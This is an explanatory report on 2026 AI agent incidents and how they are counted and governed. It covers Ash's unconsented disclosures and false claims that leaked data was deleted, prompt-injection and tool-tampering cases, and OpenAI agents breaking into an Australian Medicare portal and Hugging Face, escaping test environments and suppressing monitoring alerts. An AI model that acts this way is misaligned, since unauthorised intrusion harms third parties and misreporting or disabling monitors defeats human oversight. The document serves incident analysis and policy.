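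Some disclosures required no trick. Ash posted on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for agents, about its first week of emailing people. The post named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the conversation it was working from.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was deleted. Ash's owner could still read the email on the mail provider's website, and had to reinstall the mail setup by hand. An agent's report that it has removed leaked data is therefore poor evidence that the data is gone.

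*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classifies seven of the eleven cases as failures of identity or authorisation, meaning that the agent trusted a message or document and took an action that no authorised person had requested. The paper proposes a system for checking whether actions are authorised, so the classification suits its argument, but the disclosures by Ash and Jarvis clearly fit. Kodathala also tested 15 models against eight attacks based on the study. Among the models that completed the tests, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. The results with Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore don't carry over to every model, and paying for a more expensive model is not a reliable way to avoid these failures.

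### Drawn out by planted text

The researcher who obtained the 124 records had no access to Ash's mailbox, but Ash did and used that access on the researcher's behalf. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident with a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run.

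The compiler ran on a machine that many customers shared. It kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same folder held the billing records. Customers could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

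The machine confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file. Nobody had broken into the compiler, but the machine could not check whose authority the compiler was using, because the compiler's permission to write statistics also covered a file name that a customer had supplied.

Prompt injection puts an agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the agent uses its own access to carry out an attacker's request. The compiler took a file name in one fixed place, but an agent may treat any text it reads as a request. To leak data, the agent also needs a way to send it out, such as sending a message or posting a comment.

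The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from June 2025 that allowed a crafted email to make the assistant send out data. Copilot answers questions about a person's work by searching their emails and files, so an outsider's email can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the attack, which got past several protections Microsoft had built against it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

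Accounts of such attacks often fail to separate harm that researchers demonstrated from harm that actually occurred. Zhang and Jiang describe two cases from 2024 as real-world incidents in which the company that deployed the assistant was harmed. In one, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that planted text could make Slack's AI assistant reveal private credentials. In the other, researchers at Zenity showed that malicious calendar invitations could make Copilot forward sensitive emails. Both products were real, but by Zhang and Jiang's own account, researchers were showing what an attacker could do.

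An agent that can read credentials can leak them, just as it can leak documents. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports a test by Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They planted an instruction in a proposed code change, and Anthropic's code-review agent posted its own API key as a comment. The same instruction worked on agents from Google and GitHub, which suggests that such agents share a weakness in how they handle text and keys.

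Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and ran five current models on them. Every model caused more harm in the versions without an attacker than in the prompt-injection versions, so planted text, which the demonstrations above relied on, may not be the main danger. The incidents include deletions and payments as well as leaks, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of leak is most common.

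### Tools that change after installation

An attacker can also alter a tool the agent uses instead of altering the agent's instructions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent find and call tools made by other people. A person typically looks at a tool only when installing it, if at all, and the agent then keeps calling it under the same name.

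The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service that was not involved in making the package. Kodathala notes that the developer published 15 clean releases before adding code that passed users' email to an outsider. Security researchers exposed this in September 2025. Inspecting the earlier versions would not have revealed a problem, and their good record probably made the next update look safer.

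Nothing had changed from the agent's side. It received a legitimate request to send an email, called the right tool and got the expected result. No planted text reached the model, so there was nothing for a better-trained model or a filter for suspicious instructions to detect. If the user's approval covered only the exact content of a tool, an altered version would at least need new approval.

Some tools are malicious from the start. Underhill reports that Cisco's researchers tested an OpenClaw skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found it silently sending data to an outside server. Somebody had pushed the skill to the top of the public list, so its popularity didn't show that it was safe. Inspecting it before installation could have caught the problem.

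Timing matters more when an attacker alters software that people already trust, because an owner may have little time to react before the bad update reaches a working agent. Kodathala cites tampered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting programs to language models, which were downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. That isn't a count of victims, since automatic systems can download the same package many times.

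## What happens when an agent enters another organisation's systems?

Most of the agents that deleted or leaked data used access their users had given them, and the damage fell mainly on those users or their customers. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered computers belonging to Australian government agencies and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of these organisations had agreed to this. Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three organisations during outside tests. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all happened during test or training runs, not while released products were working for customers.

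An organisation may not notice that someone else's agent has entered its systems. The developer's logs usually hold the fullest record of what happened, so what the organisation learns, and when, depends heavily on the developer.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team was using an agent to research public spending on medicines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

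The agent couldn't find the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. It turned next to the Medicare portal, where it got past the access controls and retrieved both public and non-public files. This happened around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still June 18 in Universal Time, so both dates appear in accounts of the incident.

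OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

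The accounts disagree about credentials. In its September 10 email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. On September 28 the company published a longer account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc's summary of it, the agent took login credentials and left its own files behind. If that summary is right, the email lacked information Services Australia needed quickly, because stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them.

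Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and no attacker had planted an instruction. A human researcher who couldn't find the figure would probably have reported that it wasn't public, or written to the agency. The agent had no permission from Services Australia to go further, and OpenAI concedes that its models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case to examine whether a different model would have stopped.

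OpenAI's models also accessed three other Australian agencies in June. A model used exposed credentials to retrieve system settings and logs from the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. Agents used an exposed key to download survey totals from the Victorian Department of Health. The files they downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appear to have been public. OpenAI said that the models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies. The agencies made a mistake by exposing the credentials, but that did not give the models permission to use them.

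### Ninety-seven days

More than three months passed between the entry and the public announcement.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
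| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| September 24 | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The longest delay was between the incident and OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had apparently not been watching this run closely enough to notice when a research task turned into an intrusion, and Services Australia hadn't noticed either.

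The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI had the incident on record. It also reported the incident poorly. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check and began by testing whether the vulnerability was real. That is a sensible response to a tip, but an organisation that knows someone has already used a vulnerability also needs to work out what they took and whether they left anything behind. Although OpenAI's email did describe the access, its subject and destination made it easy to treat as an ordinary tip.

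OpenAI also told the Victorian health department on September 10, but did not tell the crime statistics bureau until September 18. The Institute of Health and Welfare heard on September 24, the same day as the public.

The government caused some of the delay. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute knew about it. In the emails, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

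### Where the Australian inquiry stands

Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. He also said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. OpenAI has also promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due before the end of the year to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

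The prime minister's department led the government's review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. The review also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious attacks weren't designed for an incident like this one. It found that uncertainty about how new the incident was kept the wider policy questions from reaching the right people early. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Services Australia was one of the agencies that worked on the review, so the review was not independent of the agency that had overlooked the email.

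On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it would set up an AI safety regulator (AAP, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) went further than the recommendation when it said Australia would require AI companies to report hacks.

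The review is finished, but the reporting rules it discusses don't exist yet. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. On November 23 it tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and much of the timeline above comes from them.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a benchmark test to measure the maximum cyberattack capability of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agents got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

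California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over the incident. His complaint says the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

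OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, though no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. These statements could both be true if OpenAI meant only that no data was changed or lost, but the customers whose datasets were accessed would probably consider their data affected.

The Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face on July 24. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government server five weeks earlier, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew.

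The Medicare agent had an innocent research question and chose on its own to answer it by intrusion, whereas the agents in the July test were supposed to hack but attacked the wrong target, Hugging Face. Removing a model's safeguards makes sense when testing the limits of what it can do, but the test environment then has to contain it, because little else keeps it out of other people's computers. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" for this reason. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

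### What the people running the tests did

Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, which partly supports the spokesperson's point because it shows that the problem isn't confined to one company. But it doesn't show that nobody could have prevented these test incidents, in which people had let many runs share a single credential, allowed a run to continue after an early alert, and wrongly left a network open.

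Each of these decisions is ordinary and probably saved somebody time. With a shared credential, staff don't have to issue a new one for every run. But they also can't tell from a log entry which run used it, and they can't cancel it to stop one misbehaving run without interrupting the others. An open network is a hazard in the same sense as the shared database in the Replit case. A model told to break into whatever it finds will find only practice targets on a closed network, but on an open one it can find a real company's systems.

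The alert matters most for deciding who was at fault, because it gave a person the chance to stop the run. California's complaint alleges more broadly that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out of the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. No court has tested this claim yet. A company that missed such signs needs better monitoring, but one that ignored them needs someone with the authority and willingness to stop a run.

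Better monitoring may not be enough either, because an alert is useful only if the agent can't reach the system that raises it. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

OpenAI has since described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged to California's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has disclosed only 27 publicly. If this is true, published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen.

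### Who has to be told, and when

Data breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. This works badly when that organisation doesn't know that an agent has entered its systems. The agent's developer may be the only party that knows, so two newer laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, are more relevant. Both require AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority.

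#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One concerns high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and wouldn't normally apply to an experimental research agent. The other applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these providers began a year later.

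An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Medicare incident doesn't obviously fit any of these. Nobody was hurt, the portal kept running, and there is no evidence that the agent saw personal data. The Hugging Face incident comes closer, because someone could argue that the third kind of harm applies if any of the five datasets held personal data about people in the EU.

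The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is more specific. It gives signatories five days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. The Hugging Face incident seems to fit that description. If the same deadline had applied to the Medicare incident, a report would have been due no later than August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

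The text of the Act doesn't settle whether any of this covers a test run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption applies because its agents were in a closed laboratory test, but a test stops being closed when the agents are inside another company's servers. Signatories to the code are also expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The argument for reporting seems stronger to the extent that the agents acted on real systems.

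#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

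The law defines such an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A third category is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Neither the Medicare nor the Hugging Face incident comes close to that threshold, and no one has reported an injury in either.

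The remaining category doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. That exclusion might not apply to the Hugging Face agents, which got past OpenAI's controls in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The category doesn't cover the Medicare agent, because the controls it got past belonged to Services Australia rather than its developer.

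Even a report made on time under either law would not have gone to Services Australia. The reports go to the AI Office and the Office of Emergency Services, and neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. That organisation needs the information most urgently, because it has to close the security hole and replace any exposed credentials. An Australian rule that copied these laws would leave the same gap unless it also required the developer to notify the victim.

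### Who is answerable

An agent isn't a legal person, so no court can convict it or order it to pay. Courts have to decide which person or company is responsible for what it did, but the law on computer intrusion was written with human intruders in mind.

The main difficulty in a criminal prosecution is proving intent. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. According to the published accounts, no one at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal or knew about the entry until weeks later. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but such a culture would be hard to prove from a single research run.

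The Australian review therefore included options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If a similar offence applied to agents, prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. The trial would focus on the company's precautions, and shared credentials, open networks and ignored alerts would be central evidence. However, "adequate" is hard to define for a technology that still surprises its developers, and a vague standard could punish a careful company or excuse a careless one.

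The US appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the AI assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. OpenAI was both developer and user in its test runs, so similar reasoning would make it the party that accessed Hugging Face. That alone wouldn't make OpenAI liable under the federal intrusion law, which also requires the access to be intentional. The user in Amazon's case had at least asked the assistant to go to Amazon.

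California has avoided the problem by suing on grounds that don't require Bonta to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. The complaint, filed on November 16, 2026, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court order to change those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The penalty is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts very many violations, so the court order is the more serious threat.

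A private victim would more likely sue for negligence, and would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused a loss. Hugging Face could cite the cost of investigating and repairing its systems as its loss. Services Australia could too, though its loss looks smaller. If an outside firm runs the test, it could also be a defendant. If that firm leaves a network open and the developer's model goes through it, both contributed to the loss, and how they divide the damages may depend on their contract. The organisation whose systems the model entered never signed that contract and may not know it exists.

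## How often does this happen, and what can the counts show?

No published collection of agent incidents can show how often agents cause harm. The collections include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and none of them counts the times an agent worked without trouble. They are still useful for finding out what kinds of harm have happened and whether researchers test for them.

### Where the cases come from

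Three collections from 2026 are large enough to compare. They overlap (at least two include the Replit deletion), so adding their totals would count some events twice.

Kumar and colleagues searched the most widely, using 17 kinds of source for the Agent Incident Registry, including older incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Every record has a link to a source and a quotation from it. One record may cover a single deletion or a whole criminal campaign with many victims. The registry also includes events in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 44 records about autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI.

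Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web in six rounds and collected 253 incidents. They wanted cases they could rebuild and test, so they kept only the 199 in which the agent's own decision caused the harm.

Zhong and colleagues studied only what coding agents did to files. Of their 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, which are mostly bug reports that users post on a product's public page. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. Zhong and colleagues classify 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

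| Collection | Period | What one entry is | Entries | Entries with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to September 2026 | An event, a campaign or a security flaw | 487 | 184 |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | An incident that an agent's decision caused | 199 | 72 |
| Zhong and colleagues | February 2024 to March 2026 | A public report about a coding agent and files | 290 | 158 |

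### How much of it is real harm

In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 of these, or 24%. That share depends mostly on how the events became known, as the figures for all 487 records show, so it is not the chance that an agent does damage.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
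| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In a responsible disclosure, a researcher tells a company about a flaw so that the company can fix it, ideally before an attacker finds it. Unsurprisingly, only 2 of the 199 disclosures involved realised harm. If researchers disclosed twice as many flaws next year, the share of all registry entries that involved realised harm would fall, even if agents hurt as many people as before.

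A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the share of records that involve realised harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those involved realised harm. Leaving that site out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest publishers raises it to 40%.

The same problem can create a false pattern in the harm rates, so these records can't show whether human approval prevents harm, though it may well do so. Among the 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, against 8% of those about systems that ask a person to approve important steps. But only 25 records concern systems with approval, and 23 of those are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm. The other two both involved realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry,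 giving each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the result was 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for systems with approval.

### Attackers and accidents

Wang and colleagues sorted their 199 incidents by the kind of evidence behind them. In 72, an agent caused harm in the wild. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 come from threat reports about attack campaigns. Prompt injection was used in 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks, but in only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild. In 62 of those 72, there was no attacker.

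AI models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and for 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. Even if the first labels missed an attacker in the other six, 56 incidents would still have none.

Of the registry's 81 cases in which a generative system acted and someone suffered harm, 44 were attacks in the wild, 34 had no adversary, and 3 were disclosures or demonstrations. Attacks make up more than half of these cases, compared with 10 of the 72 in the other catalogue.

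Different rules probably explain much of this. Wang and colleagues left out incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted, because the agent made no harmful decision of its own. The registry, however, has a category for misuse. Wang and colleagues also kept attack campaigns from threat reports separate from harm in the wild, and their search ran almost two months longer, in a year when reports of harm without an attacker rose steeply. Still, the claim that most real harm involves no attacker is less secure than the figure of 62 out of 72 suggests.

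Both catalogues support the weaker claim that much of the recorded harm had no attacker and that tests built only from attacks will miss it. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 basic cases in one such test set, InjecAgent, rely on planted instructions. An agent could pass them all and still delete a live database while fixing a bug.

The small number of prompt injections in the wild is harder to interpret. Criminals may have had little success with them so far, or some injections may have leaked data without anyone noticing. Leaks are harder to notice than deletions, which is probably part of the reason data loss accounts for 32 of the 72 incidents in the wild and data disclosure for only 10.

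### How bad the reported cases are

Zhong and colleagues give the most detail on severity, at least for files. Their figures cover the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, so they include both harm that happened and harm that could have happened. In 42% of these reports, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on. It affected system files in 15% of the reports, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as keys in 13%. A saved history of the project would not have helped in any of these cases.

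Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss, with 23% total and 17% partial, for instance when the agent destroyed work that the user had not yet saved to the project's history. In another 29%, the damage took the user substantial effort to repair, and in 31% it was easy to repair.

The 40% is probably too high for file accidents in general, because someone who restores a file in a minute has much less reason to write about it than someone who loses a year of photographs. Unnoticed harm biases the collection in the other direction, because people can't report what they never notice. Where user awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm at once and 8% remained unaware. The collection includes that 8% only because security researchers reported those cases.

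### Why the counts give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the second number exposure and explains it with self-driving cars. A company whose cars drive more miles can report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe. One study of Waymo's cars could go further than the public crash reports because it also had the distance driven without a human driver, 7.14 million miles. It could then compare the cars' crash rate with an estimate for human drivers.

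AI agents have no standard unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. One could measure harm per user, session, task or tool call, and the trend might depend on the choice. If people start giving agents longer jobs, harm per session can go up while harm per tool call goes down.

When nobody publishes how much an AI system is used, researchers can estimate it indirectly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that estimates the use of deepfake software from the number of GitHub users who have starred the main open-source tools. The model also uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. A similar estimate for coding agents would be rough, because a popular tool may have many casual users but few who connect it to a live database.

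The companies that make and run agents have much better information. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face intrusion covered billions of runs, far more than any outside catalogue could. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with such companies to get their audit data, ideally including near misses, which are failures that a person or a safeguard caught in time. Public catalogues contain few near misses, and, as Kumar and colleagues point out, people seldom report that a control worked.

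Counts of near misses would have to come from automatic logs rather than voluntary reports. NASA runs aviation's long-standing confidential system for voluntary reports, and it warns that they can't show how often something happens. Company logs would avoid that problem, but the company that holds them also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues still see some value in such figures, but they want companies to be open about their definitions and methods, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

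For the same reasons, the catalogues can't be used to rank products. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 53 involved products from Anthropic, 50 from OpenAI and 22 from Google. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports about files. Wang and colleagues think their counts probably reflect the size and openness of each product's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from those companies' own evaluations. A company that handled all its bug reports in private and published no evaluations would look safer in all of these collections.

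### The same count, opposite trends

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues has 63 eligible incidents for all of 2025 and 136 for January to October 2026. The monthly average rose from 5.25 to 13.6, an increase by a factor of about 2.6. Whether agents became more dangerous depends on how much more people used them. The table below combines the real incident counts with invented numbers of sessions.

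| Year | Reported incidents per month | Agent sessions per month | Reported incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.25 | 10 million | 0.53 |
| 2026, if use doubled | 13.6 | 20 million | 0.68 |
| 2026, if use grew fivefold | 13.6 | 50 million | 0.27 |

Reported incidents per session rose by about 30% if use doubled, stayed level if use grew about 2.6 times, and fell by almost half if use grew fivefold.

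All of this assumes that the same share of incidents becomes public each year. Suppose instead that use grew fivefold, and that 1 incident in 100 became public in 2025 but only 1 in 200 in 2026. The true number of incidents would then have risen from 525 to 2,720 a month, but the risk per session would have hardly changed.

The share of incidents that get reported probably shifts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to track AI incidents against AI use, describes two opposing effects. Growing public interest leads to more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The paper's guess is that underreporting is by far the larger problem.

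Splitting the incidents by type makes the counts slightly more informative. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, which is about 1.4 times as many per month. So unless use grew more than sevenfold, incidents without an attacker became more common per session, or at least people reported them more often. The slower rise in attacks is weak evidence of the risk to users, because 88 of those 109 incidents are researchers' demonstrations, and their number depends much more on how many researchers are looking for flaws than on how many people use agents.

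### Errors in the reports

Some published reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared their 253 records with the most detailed sources they could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 records as they stood and corrected 76 (about 30%), usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Another 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 (fewer than 1%) conflicted with their sources. A count of incidents can still be right when many dates and model names are wrong, but a claim about which model did the most damage is much less reliable.

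One of the two contradicted records was about a Swedish television season. On October 14, 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, a month before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the claim came from unnamed sources, and the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of any AI involvement. That article's headline still presented the deletion by an agent as fact. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026), published the same day, put the claim as a question instead.

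*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could work on the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

Not every headline included the correction. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, published on October 15, included TV4's finding only in the text. Anyone who collected incidents by headline would have counted this one as an agent deletion.

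TV4 was investigating the loss of its own show, so its finding is not independent. But its programme director denied the AI claim on the record, which is better evidence than a newspaper's unnamed sources.

Companies sometimes have a reason to play down an agent's role. Wang and colleagues list an outage at Amazon's cloud service that news reports blamed on the company's coding agent, Kiro. The agent had reportedly decided to delete and rebuild an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can delete an environment only if the access controls allow it. The person compiling the list has to decide whether to count such a case as an agent incident or a human error.

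### Surveys by security companies

Companies that sell security products for agents also publish surveys, typically giving the percentage of firms that had an agent incident in the past year. This percentage is a share of the people who answered, so a firm that tried one agent for an afternoon counts as much as one that ran a million sessions. It is not a failure rate, though it looks more like one than anything in the catalogues does.

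Respondents may also have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident, so the total can mix blocked commands and wrong answers with deleted databases. If nobody checks the survey responses against logs or documents, mistakes remain. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to respond. The company that writes the questions and picks the respondents will sell more if the number is high.

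Counts from a company's own monitoring are better because they start from recorded events. But a company that spends more on detection will find more incidents, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists as a bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

A count can be useful even if the people who made it have a commercial interest. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest. But they give a source for each record, so a sceptical reader can check whether a doubtful case happened. Readers can't check individual cases in a survey that publishes only percentages, so it deserves less weight than a catalogue, even one with many errors.

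## Is the model at fault, or its surroundings?

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, work on a problem. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. One of them called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

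Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also quotes the company saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Part of the dispute is about scale. Amazon wrote that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second event affecting its cloud "entirely false". But Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* describes the earlier incident as affecting no "customer-facing" service, so customers may not have noticed it.

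The rest of the dispute is about blame, and there both sides could be right.

### The case for each side

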